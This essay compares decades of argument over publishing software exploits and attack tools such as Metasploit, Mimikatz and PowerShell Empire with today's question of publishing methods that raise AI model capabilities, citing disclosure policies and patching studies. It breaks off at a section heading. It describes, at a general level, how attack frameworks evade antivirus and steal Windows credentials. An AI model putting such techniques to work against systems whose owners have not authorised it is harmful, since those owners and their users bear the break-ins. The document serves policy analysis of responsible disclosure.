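# Releasing attack tools in computer security as a precedent for publishing AI elicitation methods

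## Exploits, attack tools, disclosure rules and AI elicitation

An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw in software to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. Anyone who downloads a published exploit can use it, so the administrator of a hospital network could test the hospital's machines with it, and an extortionist could use it to lock them. Researchers have argued since the 1990s over whether to publish exploits, and they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication.

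People who test AI models now face a similar choice about whether to publish their methods. A trained model often performs well below its best when a user simply types a request, so testers have developed methods, called elicitation, to get better performance from it. Anyone who reads about these methods and has access to a model can use them too. How far the experience of computer security applies depends on what researchers in each field publish and what happens to it afterwards.

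### The life of a flaw

On 30 October 2026 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in macOS to Apple. The team's public *Reporting Transparency* page lists the report and Apple's deadline, 28 January 2027. The listing omits technical details and any proof of concept (a minimal exploit written to show that a flaw is real), as the news site The Record reported when the team introduced these listings in 2025. Vendors receive a detailed technical description and a notice of the deadline, according to Project Zero's disclosure FAQ (2019).

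Normally the vendor's engineers then write a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. A flaw is called a zero-day if it becomes known, or someone attacks it, before a patch exists. Releasing a patch reveals the flaw, since an attacker can compare the program before and after the update, find what changed and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. Language models have made this so quick that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats a delay of zero between patch and exploit as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

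A patch protects nobody until it is installed on the device. Willis (2025), also writing for Project Zero, pointed out that when a chip maker gives a fix to the manufacturer of a phone or other product built from many suppliers' parts, the device's owner is still as exposed as before. Security professionals call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap.

Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes it in detail at once, often with exploit code. The vendor, users and attackers all learn of it on the same day, before a patch exists, though users can at least switch off the affected feature. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a patch or a deadline. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes full disclosure as a reaction to vendors who failed to act on reports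 or threatened to sue the people who sent them. A fixed deadline is a milder response to the same behaviour, because the vendor gets advance notice but cannot delay publication by stalling.

### Deadlines, old and new

For five years the best-known disclosure deadline was Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which dates from 2021. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch so that users had time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published the details on day 90, though a vendor who was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. For flaws already under attack, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

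The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from outside researchers and passes them on to vendors, allows more time. As of September 2026, its *Disclosure Policy* gave vendors 120 days, or between 30 and 90 if their first patch was faulty. The limit used to be 180 days, and in *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* (2022) the programme said the cut had helped get vendors to fix flaws faster.

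On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule with "Full 90", under which it publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists. The wait falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich gives several reasons. Now that AI is used to search for flaws, a second party is more likely to find the same one during the wait. The 30 days after a patch create "a false sense of secrecy" if attackers can read the patch at once. The team also can no longer negotiate with vendors over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

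Full 90 gives users more time to update than 90+30 when a vendor patches early, so the change is less uniformly strict than it looks. Suppose Apple patches the macOS flaw on day 47, 16 December. The details would appear on 15 January under 90+30 and on 28 January under Full 90, which gives users nearly two more weeks to update. If the patch came on day 83, users would have 30 days under the old rule but only a week under the new one. As long as the deadline stays at 90 days, the new rule gives customers more time only if their vendor patches before day 60, and less if it patches later.

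Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in other people's software, shortened its own disclosure window. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Much like Project Zero, Anthropic reasons that models rediscover each other's finds and also help to write the fixes. But it will still wait 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details, a pause that Project Zero has just abolished. Whether the pause helps depends on how many attackers can work back from a patch to an exploit. It keeps less able attackers out for a month if that work still takes some skill, but protects nobody if anyone with a language model can do it. Neither announcement includes measurements that would settle the question.

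### Four things a researcher can publish

"Publishing a flaw" covers several different acts. A flaw report describes where the mistake is and what it could lead to, but an attacker still has to write the exploit. A proof of concept does some of that work, though it often only crashes a program. An exploit module, such as those in the Metasploit collection, is a finished, packaged exploit, and the user only has to supply a target and a few settings. A general attack framework performs attack steps that do not depend on any single flaw.

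Happe and Cito give sqlmap and command-and-control frameworks as examples of general tools. Sqlmap looks for one class of database weakness on any website. Command-and-control frameworks let testers control machines they have already broken into. The maker of one commercial framework, Cobalt Strike, often checks its buyers' backgrounds, but anyone can download the open-source equivalents.

A vulnerability report, a proof of concept and an exploit module all lose their value to attackers as users install the patch, and for each there is a vendor whom the finder can tell first. A general attack framework can't be patched away and has no single vendor to warn, so a 90-day wait would accomplish little. Arguments over releasing a framework are therefore about who gets it and how much skill it replaces.

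Happe and Cito group AI-driven hacking tools, meaning the prompts and the program around the model, with general attack tools. They conclude that researchers can release them as the security industry releases its other tools, and should report individual flaws they find to the vendors. The classification seems right, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how much the prompts and program add to what the model can do when an attacker just asks it.

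### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task. The tester may write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, let it use more computation at run time, train it further, or put it inside a scaffold. A scaffold, also called a harness, is a program that uses the model without changing it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines it as a program that calls the model repeatedly, tracks the state of the work and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. Elicitation differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

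Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) give a harmless example in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They set models tasks from machine-learning competitions, in which contestants build a program that makes good predictions from a dataset. In the simplest setup, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to write the whole program in one reply, with another try if the program crashed. In the next setup, the same model could open the files, run code and look at the results before giving its final answer. This made by far the largest difference of any change they tested.

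They then added the kind of scaffolding specialists build for such tasks, and it hardly helped. With GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters), a single long session with a few simple tools reached a medal-level score 55.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% with three parallel sessions and only 33.3% with three that could send each other messages.

Weaker models can gain more from a scaffold. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a film question that depended on who produced *Blow Out*. Their basic scaffold let the model search twice, but the second search only restated the question, and in 128 runs the model never reached the entry on the producer, George Litto. An improved scaffold left the model's parameters unchanged but used the second search to look up the name found in the first. The model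 then reached the entry in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

Evaluators put this effort into elicitation because they have to judge what a model could do in the wrong hands, and a capable attacker will keep trying after a disappointing first answer. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers as stand-ins for a human adversary. If they are at least as skilled and well staffed as the adversary, their best result is an upper bound on the adversary's. No developer can hire a team to match the entire research community, which may find a better scaffold next month, but when new methods are published, the testers can read whatever the attackers can and run the tests again.

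### The five-to-twenty-times figure

The gains from elicitation are often expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stated in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) that elicitation techniques can bring improvements comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. These figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) and almost certainly come from that paper.

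Davidson and colleagues compared gains on different kinds of tests using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. In one case, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about a thousandth of the compute used in its original training.

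Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed produced gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. "Five to twenty" is therefore a slightly inaccurate summary, because both numbers are lower bounds. One technique had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. They worked from other people's published results rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

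The figure is also old, as it describes models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since trained many of the add-ons from that period, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) put the gain from early reasoning models at around ten times on three science and mathematics tests, but that includes the effect of extra training as well as longer thinking.

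Other recent work measures how much elicitation raises test scores, and the results are uneven. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software-engineering problems by almost 40% in late 2024, but that this advantage had since begun to shrink. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, kept the scaffold simple and let models work for longer. Ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, though the gain varied widely between models. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models examined were still improving when the budget ran out.

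Kim and colleagues come closest to the old comparison with a bigger model. On a test of identifying which criminal charges fit a case, a 20-billion-parameter model with an improved scaffold scored 16 points higher than a 120-billion-parameter model with the basic scaffold when each had a single attempt. When each had 64 attempts and needed only one success, the larger model scored 4 points higher. The improved scaffold had mostly made the small model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which helps an attacker who can retry freely less than the single-attempt score suggests.

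### One flaw or many tasks

Like an exploit, an elicitation method reveals what an attacker could get a system to do. People may not know this even when they have the program or model in front of them. Publishing the exploit or method informs both them and attackers.

An exploit works against a particular flaw, while a good prompt or scaffold can raise a model's performance on many tasks at once, most of them harmless. A vendor can make an exploit useless by patching the flaw, but no patch can remove the improvement from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

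Elicitation methods vary a good deal in how many tasks they improve. Davidson and colleagues credited asking a model to think step by step with a gain of more than nine times on many benchmarks. Kim and colleagues tuned a scaffold on medical diagnosis, criminal charges and chemical reactions together, then tried it on three sets of texts it had not been built for. On single attempts, it helped slightly with two of them, but over 64 attempts it did worse than the plain version on all three. A scaffold that narrow is more like an exploit module than a general attack framework.

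## The arguments for and against releasing attack tools freely

In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema gave away SATAN, a program that scanned a network and listed the known weaknesses it found. Both administrators and strangers could run it, but it did not exploit the weaknesses. People got exploits from full-disclosure mailing lists such as Bugtraq and, later, Full Disclosure. The exploits researchers posted there varied in quality, and a careful user had to read and often repair the code before running it, until Metasploit removed most of that work.

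### What Metasploit packaged

HD Moore wrote the first version of Metasploit around 2002, while working for a firm that did penetration tests for credit unions, breaking into their networks at their request to show how a criminal would get in. Testers need working exploits because a client may ignore a list of missing patches until somebody shows what an intruder could do. Moore told Rhysider, the host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that by then many of the people who used to share exploits had taken jobs, got into trouble or come to doubt the ethics of sharing them. Others had started selling exploits. Moore told Roberts, in *The mind of HD Moore*, that researchers were asking why they should give away information that the firm iDefense would buy.

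Moore released Metasploit in 2003 as free, open-source software. Its second version split an attack into two interchangeable parts, an exploit and a payload. The exploit gets past the target's defences, and the payload then does what the attacker wants on the machine, such as opening a command line or running an uploaded file. Older exploits usually came with one payload built in, so anyone who wanted a different one had to rebuild the program. A Metasploit user could choose an exploit, a payload and a target from the available options and launch the attack.

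The framework also varied the attack code on every run, so detection products that looked for known patterns often missed it. Testers had good reason to want this, because they can't learn whether a server is vulnerable if antivirus software stops the test first. But intruders also want to get past antivirus software.

Almost everyone disliked Metasploit at first. Moore's employer feared liability if a criminal used it, and the credit unions did not want their security testers giving exploits away. People who traded exploits privately were angrier. One of them attacked a demonstration server at Moore's firm through an unknown flaw in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. The attack crashed the server, but Moore had recorded the traffic and recovered the exploit from it. He told Samba's developers about the flaw and put his own, better version of the exploit on the Metasploit site. At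 least one attacker already had the exploit, so Moore had not created the danger, but he had made it possible for many more people to attack Samba through the same flaw.

### Moore's reasons and his critics

Moore's main argument for publishing exploits was that people need them for testing. In 2006 he told Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, that administrators ran Metasploit to justify installing patches, developers ran it to see whether their patches worked, and consultants used it in penetration tests. Makers of security products also tested their products against it. Anyone who writes a detection rule needs an attack to test it on, and customers need one to check that the product works.

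Moore also assumed that someone else had already found any flaw he found. The public had learned of several of the worst flaws of the period, including one in how Windows handled WMF image files, only after someone caught an attacker using them. By 2012 he could add that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs had come from a live attack, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*.

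Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security agreed that a single organisation could lower its own risk with Metasploit. But he argued that the total risk across all organisations went up, because attackers could use a new module before most organisations had time to patch. Moore and Lindstrom could both be right. A bank with a security team tests its machines, patches them within days and lowers its risk, while a dental practice that has never heard of Metasploit faces more people who can break in. Which effect is larger depends on how many organisations test and patch as the bank does.

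Marcus Ranum, head of security at Tenable, doubted that anyone knew enough to say whether releasing attack tools freely helps or harms security. He had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk, but had since come to think that easy attacks also push owners to harden their systems. Joshua Corman of Akamai proposed a half-serious rule, "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows as fast as Metasploit does. The rule implies that a company must be able to withstand the current version of Metasploit to be safe from even amateur attackers.

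In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems with an attack based largely on a proof of concept that the security researcher David Litchfield had presented at the Black Hat conference. The owners of those systems had not installed an available patch. Litchfield told TechTarget that after the worm he no longer saw his work as merely an intellectual pursuit. He still defended Metasploit, arguing that without it criminals would write their own tools and testers would have none.

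Metasploit's official policy, as Moore described it in Threatpost's *Q&A*, was that the project could add a module for any publicly known flaw, patched or not. A flaw counted as public once attackers were using it, or once its details or patch had come out. There was no waiting period like the one Project Zero later applied. The policy covered when the project could add a module, but set no common rule for how the finder of a flaw should disclose it.

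Moore's own practice varied with the vendor. He once kept quiet about a Windows flaw for six months because Microsoft, as he heard it, had threatened to stop sponsoring a conference. In July 2006, after finding more than 100 browser flaws, he published one every day for a month to pressure the browsers' makers. He told Rhysider that publishing at once was the fastest way to get a flaw fixed, "Whether it's responsible or not". He had no faith in telling only a trusted few. He told Roberts that CERT, an organisation that handles reports of flaws, had let some customers buy early notice of them, and that someone had turned that information into an exploit.

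### The Java flaw of 2012

The policy's hardest test was a flaw in Java, which ran inside most web browsers at the time. Attackers could exploit it when a victim simply visited a malicious page. Oracle, which owned Java, had known of the flaw since April 2012, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Fail to Act Quickly to Patch Java 7 Vulnerability*, and was expected to fix it in a scheduled update in mid-October. By late August intruders were using it against selected targets.

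Researchers then published a proof of concept late on Sunday 26 August, which was well documented and easy to modify, according to the security training organisation SANS. A Metasploit module appeared the same day, according to eWeek's *Java Zero-Day Attack Threats Widening, Security Experts Warn*. Within days the makers of BlackHole, a kit that criminals used to infect visitors to web pages, had added the exploit too. By 29 August at least 100 web domains were spreading it and the attack had tens of thousands of new victims, according to Dark Reading's *New reliable Java attack spreading fast uses two zero day bugs* (2012). Intruders had first used the exploit to install remote-control software on chosen machines, but criminals were now using it to install programs that steal from bank accounts.

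Oracle released a patch on 30 August, about six weeks early. Mila Parkour, a researcher who had urged Oracle to hurry, had noted that it almost never issued patches outside its schedule. CRN's *Oracle Issues Patch To Close Java 7 Vulnerability* reported that the Metasploit team at Rapid7, which by then owned Metasploit, found that its exploit no longer worked against the patched version.

Both sides can use this case. The module followed Moore's policy exactly, since attackers were already using the flaw, and it gave defenders a way to check the patch as soon as it came out. But the attacks went from few and targeted before publication to indiscriminate afterwards. It is hard to say how much of that change Metasploit caused, because BlackHole's makers may not have used the module, and without it they would still have had the live attack and the proof of concept. It is also unclear what led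 to the early patch. Publicity may have forced it, or the mass infections may have, and the publicity had probably helped cause the infections.

### The cost argument

The 2019 dispute was largely about general attack frameworks rather than exploits for particular flaws. One of its triggers was a new version of PowerShell Empire, a free framework for controlling Windows machines after a break-in. Empire's maintainers had written that it would remain a major method for state-backed intruders and malware authors. Richard Bejtlich, an incident response veteran, quoted the sentence on Twitter and asked, "SO WHY ARE YOU UPDATING IT?" Miessler, a security writer, reproduced the exchange.

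Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, was the dispute's main instigator. He accepted that offensive security tools serve security, but saw no viable justification for putting them on the open internet for anyone to take. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) summarised his argument that unrestricted release gives intruders capabilities that are free, deniable and semi-disposable. An intruder who has spent a year writing a tool loses some of that work when a defender discovers it, while one who downloaded a tool can download another.

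Bejtlich set out the argument at greater length in *Security community tools help intruders*. He argued that defenders had spent a decade telling each other to make intrusions more expensive, while penetration testers were doing the intruders' research and development for them. Public tools also make it harder to identify an attacker, since a tool points to a particular group only if no one else has it. And publication gives every criminal with an internet connection a technique that was previously known only to a few top groups, which attack relatively few targets.

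The usual reply is that intruders would otherwise write their own tools. Amit Serper, a security researcher, made this argument to Bejtlich and added that defenders would then face tools they didn't know. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, the blogger daniel-infosec called this the most valid objection to Thompson but still thought it failed. If criminals had to build their own tools, they would have to spend money on programmers that they could otherwise spend elsewhere. People who raise the objection therefore accept that publication saves intruders something and dispute only whether the saving matters. It probably matters a good deal to a small gang but little to an intelligence agency.

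Bejtlich also questioned how many top groups would have had the tools anyway. He argued that public researchers now equal or exceed most of those groups in skill. Investigators often find the groups using public tools, and cannot tell whether they have set aside better private tools or never had any. This is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because a group with excellent private tools has good reason to save them for difficult targets.

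### The replies to Thompson

Dan Borges answered Thompson in *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), arguing that free tools let organisations with little money look for their own weaknesses and that restricting the tools would handicap the most vulnerable. An intruder who runs a popular public tool unchanged saves development time but is more likely to get caught, because makers of detection products can study the code as soon as it appears. The makers of Cobalt Strike restrict sales by vetting customers, but Borges reported that most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were running cracked copies.

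The point about detection is a good one, but it weakens as intruders adapt. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* describes some attackers who use open-source tools unchanged and others who encrypt a well-known tool and wrap it in their own loader, which unpacks it in memory. The second group still has to write only the loader, which is far less work than writing a framework.

Detection also requires staff. Bejtlich's side cited a 2018 survey by the research company Gartner of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, which found that 35% had no cybersecurity staff. In Daniel-infosec's experience, most companies barely manage basic compliance, and few could turn a newly published tool into a working defence. In a later comment on the newsletter Venture in Security, Bejtlich called those who benefit the "security one percent" and judged offensive tools a net loss overall. Lindstrom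 had made much the same complaint about Metasploit in 2012.

Borges's partial answer is that the companies selling detection products should write the rules that detect attack tools. A dental practice doesn't need a security team if its antivirus supplier has studied the attack tool Empire. How well this works depends on how quickly suppliers react and whether the practice has bought a product that can recognise the tool. For similar reasons, Miessler favours releasing more tools if an organisation or a country can learn from them and improve. Where nobody can realistically defend against a tool, or the people at risk have no means to respond, Miessler would at least discuss controls.

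Scriptjunkie's outline includes two further arguments for release. The first is that people without money or connections learn the trade from public code and show employers what they can do by publishing their own. The second is that a rule against "evasive" or "concealing" code would also cover antivirus software, which uses the same techniques. This is a strong argument against a law but a much weaker one against an author's decision to keep one tool private, since the author knows what the tool is for. Even Bejtlich saw no point in asking researchers to stop publishing. He asked them only to release each new tool with instructions for detecting and blocking it.

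### Mimikatz

Defenders of open release often cite Mimikatz, a program by the French developer Benjamin Delpy that extracts passwords and other credentials from the memory of a Windows computer. Windows kept them there so that people would not have to retype their password each time they opened files on another machine. An intruder who controlled one office computer could run Mimikatz to collect the credentials of everyone who had recently logged in, possibly including an administrator's, and use them to enter the rest of the network.

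Microsoft responded by letting Windows run the process that holds the secrets as a "protected process", which ordinary programs cannot read even with administrator rights. It then introduced Credential Guard, which moves the secrets into an isolated area that the main operating system cannot read directly. Scriptjunkie credits Mimikatz with both changes and argues that defences against a whole class of attack tend to arrive only after someone publishes the technique and working code for it. Patching a single flaw would not have provided this kind of defence, because Mimikatz exploited a design that Microsoft had chosen for convenience.

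Intruders also took up Mimikatz, which became a staple of state-backed break-ins almost immediately after its release, according to IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Delpy released the program in 2011, but the protected process arrived only with Windows 8.1 in 2013 and Credential Guard with Windows 10 in 2015, and an organisation got neither until it had upgraded and switched them on. The harm therefore fell on everyone who ran Windows years before these protections arrived, and those who kept their systems current were protected first.

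It is uncertain how much of that harm would have happened anyway. According to Borges, Delpy published the source code only after a clandestine service had stolen it from him at a conference in Russia, so at least one capable intruder already had it. Ordinary criminals, who did not have it, gained the most from its release. Microsoft might eventually have protected its passwords without Delpy, but it had left the design in place for years, and the practitioners who credit Mimikatz with the change are probably right. The Mimikatz case is a good argument for publishing a technique that exposes a weakness in a product whose maker can redesign it. It is a weaker argument for releasing a framework like Empire, because much of Empire uses Windows functions that administrators need for their own work.

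### Which free tools turn up in malware

For years people argued about releasing attack tools mostly from experience and conviction. Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, set out to supply data on attackers' use of these tools (Litvak 2020, *VB2020*). He compiled leading open-source attack projects in many configurations, because the same source code can produce quite different machine code depending on the settings. He then searched a database of millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns. For tools written as scripts, which leave no compiled code to match, he relied on other companies' published reports.

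ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the size of the collection as 129 tools, whereas The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes 80 compiled projects and 29 scripts, 109 in total. The difference hardly affects the findings.

Litvak found that groups at every level, from minor malware gangs to government agencies, had adopted freely released attack tools. The most popular kinds were memory injection code, which runs a program inside another program's memory so that no suspicious file appears on the disk, and remote access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from a distance. Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar were the most popular remote access tools. Mimikatz was by far the most popular tool for moving from one machine to the next.

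The least skilled users pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More capable criminals customised what they took. The most sophisticated users, often but not always working for states, built public components into their own toolsets or used them selectively. Turla, a state-linked group, had used Metasploit for two years to gain its first entry. If the attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a program that anyone could have downloaded, which gave Turla the deniability that Thompson had complained of.

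Two of the results bear on whether intruders would have had the tools anyway. Free tools for stealing credentials were unpopular, and Litvak believed this was because underground forums offered better ones. In that category the criminal market was ahead of the public researchers, and publication added little. But intruders also rarely adopted free tools that took deep understanding to use, however powerful they were. People who won't learn to use a complicated free tool are unlikely to write one themselves. This supports the argument that free tools spare intruders the expense of developing their own, at least for the less skilled groups. The most skilled groups may have used the complicated tools but rewritten them so thoroughly that pattern matching missed them.

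The study shows that intruders use freely released code, but it can't establish how many break-ins would have failed, or never begun, without it. Nor does it measure the benefits of release. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on those benefits was missing and that he remained ambivalent. He had the most doubts about remote access tools and command-and-control frameworks, because they come with everything an intruder needs for the next break-in. Intruders still use publicly available tools. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods that MITRE updated in May 2026, includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used such tools.

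Based on his findings, Litvak advises tool authors to make a tool complicated enough to put off casual users or, failing that, to leave odd values in the code that defenders can detect. For example, Mimikatz can forge the digital tickets that Windows networks accept as proof of identity, and by default a forged ticket is valid for ten years. No normal ticket lasts that long, so defenders can search for ones that do. Experts will change the setting, so the search works only against intruders who paste code without reading it.

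But making a tool complicated also shuts out the students and overworked administrators whom supporters of free release want to help. The odd values don't hinder honest users. Even without them, public code can make its users easier to detect. Intezer found a batch of almost undetected tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean group, by searching for a public memory-injection library that the group had used.

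### Facts and responsibility

Much of the dispute is about facts that could in principle be established, such as how many groups would pay to replace a free tool, how long replacing it would take them, and how many defenders change anything after a release. Thompson and Borges would presumably still disagree if they had these numbers, but about less. Researchers have since measured some of what happens after exploits for particular flaws are published. For general frameworks, the dispute produced little evidence beyond Litvak's map, which covers only one side.

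The two sides might also agree on every number and still disagree about what a researcher owes to strangers. Thompson and Borges both hold that the guilty person is the one who commits the crime. Borges otherwise blames insecure systems and the people responsible for running them. Bejtlich thinks authors should consider the harm they can foresee, even when someone else causes it. The two sides are similarly split over who may decide. Moore objected to any special group that somebody had "deemed" trustworthy. Daniel-infosec replied that medicine and law restrict who may practise, that some medicines require a doctor's prescription, and that security work can do enough harm to justify similar restrictions.

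Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, tried to settle cases by their consequences alone, regardless of motive. Caudill says a researcher should ask whether an attacker of average skill could work out the exploit unaided, whether users have had time to install a patch, whether they can tell without the tool that they are affected, and whether staying silent would delay the fix. These questions are sensible for a single flaw, but the ones about patches can't be answered for a framework such as Empire.

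The arguments for and against release may not settle whether to publish even a single flaw. Caudill once published an article on the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The article showed victims how they might recover their files without paying, but it also showed the criminals what to correct. Caudill expected it to do more good than harm, and years later was still not sure that publishing it had been ethical.

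Patrick Fussell, who leads the team at IBM that simulates attacks for clients, used to favor sharing among professionals. He has become more hesitant because AI developers train models on public security research. A few years ago, someone who read about a technique still had to set up a lab and learn from several failures, and defenders could use that time. Fussell argues that a model now does much of this work for the reader, though he doesn't measure how much time defenders have lost. He already sees speakers describing techniques at conferences without releasing the full code, and he expects the best new work to move into private groups.

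## What happened to attacks and patching after exploit code was published

Individual flaws are better documented than attack frameworks. Most known flaws have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each a number and publication date. Vendors date their patches, exploit collections date their contents, and companies that sell network sensors log attempted attacks. Researchers can use these dates to check whether attacks or repairs come sooner when exploit code is public. But they are always comparing flaws that people chose to handle differently, and those flaws often differed to begin with.

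### Do vendors patch sooner?

HD Moore published flaws at once because he thought it made vendors hurry. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was already public. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret would take 100 days on average. Making the flaw public would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the average to about 40 days.

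Moore was probably right that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But the comparison was between secret and public flaws, so it can't show whether publishing exploit code speeds vendors up more than a description alone.

Patches also affect attacks. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) estimated how attacks change as a flaw goes from secret to public to patched. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, although they gradually rose again. If nobody had published the flaw before the patch, attacks spiked before they declined. The likely reason, which Project Zero also gives today, is that a patch shows attackers where the mistake was. Keeping an exploit private after the patch therefore protects users only for as long as attackers need to write their own.

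### Does full disclosure spread attacks?

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws that finders had first reported only to the vendor or a few others. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the firms were clients of a managed security provider, according to a course summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya.

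Attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure led firms to put up defences earlier, so attackers moved on to other flaws. For that reason, the two researchers don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

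The inference is reasonable, though Mitra and Ransbotham observed only the end of the attacks and not the defences themselves. The same number of attacks may also do more damage if they come earlier, because more machines are unpatched in the first week than in the sixth month. And the firms they studied paid for network monitoring. A dental practice without it would face the earlier attacks and might never get the earlier defences. Mitra and Ransbotham themselves note that poorer and less sophisticated users may bear more of the harm.

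Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suspect that attackers favour these periods because security staff have too much to patch. If so, the problem has probably grown, since Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 45% more new CVE entries in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

### Does early exploit code help defenders?

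The largest study of exploit code itself is *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, published in 2021 by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, paid for the study and supplied the data, and Cyentia, a research firm, did the analysis. The study covers 59,695 flaws added to the CVE list from 2017 to 2020. Nearly 500 organisations provided patching records for 13 million machines and other assets, and the security company Fortinet and others provided records of attacks.

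Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had used about one in five of the flaws with public code, compared with about one in 40 of the rest. But nearly two thirds of the flaws they used had no known public code.

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found that attacks came earlier relative to the patch when exploit code was published before the patch. Volume 7 tests three hypotheses about why.

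According to the first, early code helps defenders because it persuades them to act sooner. The records point slightly the other way. Organisations took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw when the code preceded the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. They needed 112 days and 97 days respectively to deal with half of the affected machines. (The averages are approximations, because many machines remained unpatched when the study ended.)

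Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute also took this as evidence that early exploit code does not make vendors release patches any faster. But they measured how quickly customers fixed their machines, not how quickly vendors wrote the patches. They also counted the days from the flaw's CVE entry, so if a vendor was still working on the patch then, the wait for it was included in the customers' time. This may explain some of the ten-day difference.

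The second hypothesis is that early exploit code lets security companies write detection rules sooner, so attacks only appear to start earlier. If so, many detections should appear on the day a new rule is released, because the attacks were already happening unnoticed. For 17% of the flaws, at least one sensor detected an attack on that day. But those first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity, most of which built up gradually over months.

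Detection rules also tended to arrive later when exploit code was published before the patch. Kenna and Cyentia suspect that coordinated disclosure gives vendors and security companies time to prepare together, and that sudden publication disrupts this. People who write detection rules probably do need an attack to test them on, as Moore had argued, but a researcher can send them one privately.

The third hypothesis, that early code helps attackers, was the only one the analysts could not reject. Attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code preceded the patch. Among all attacked flaws, those with public code, whenever it appeared, saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an intruder run programs on a remote machine, the difference was nearly thirtyfold. Kenna and Cyentia concluded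 that releasing exploits before a patch helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that releasing them at any time might too.

### What the 98 days and the fifteenfold difference measure

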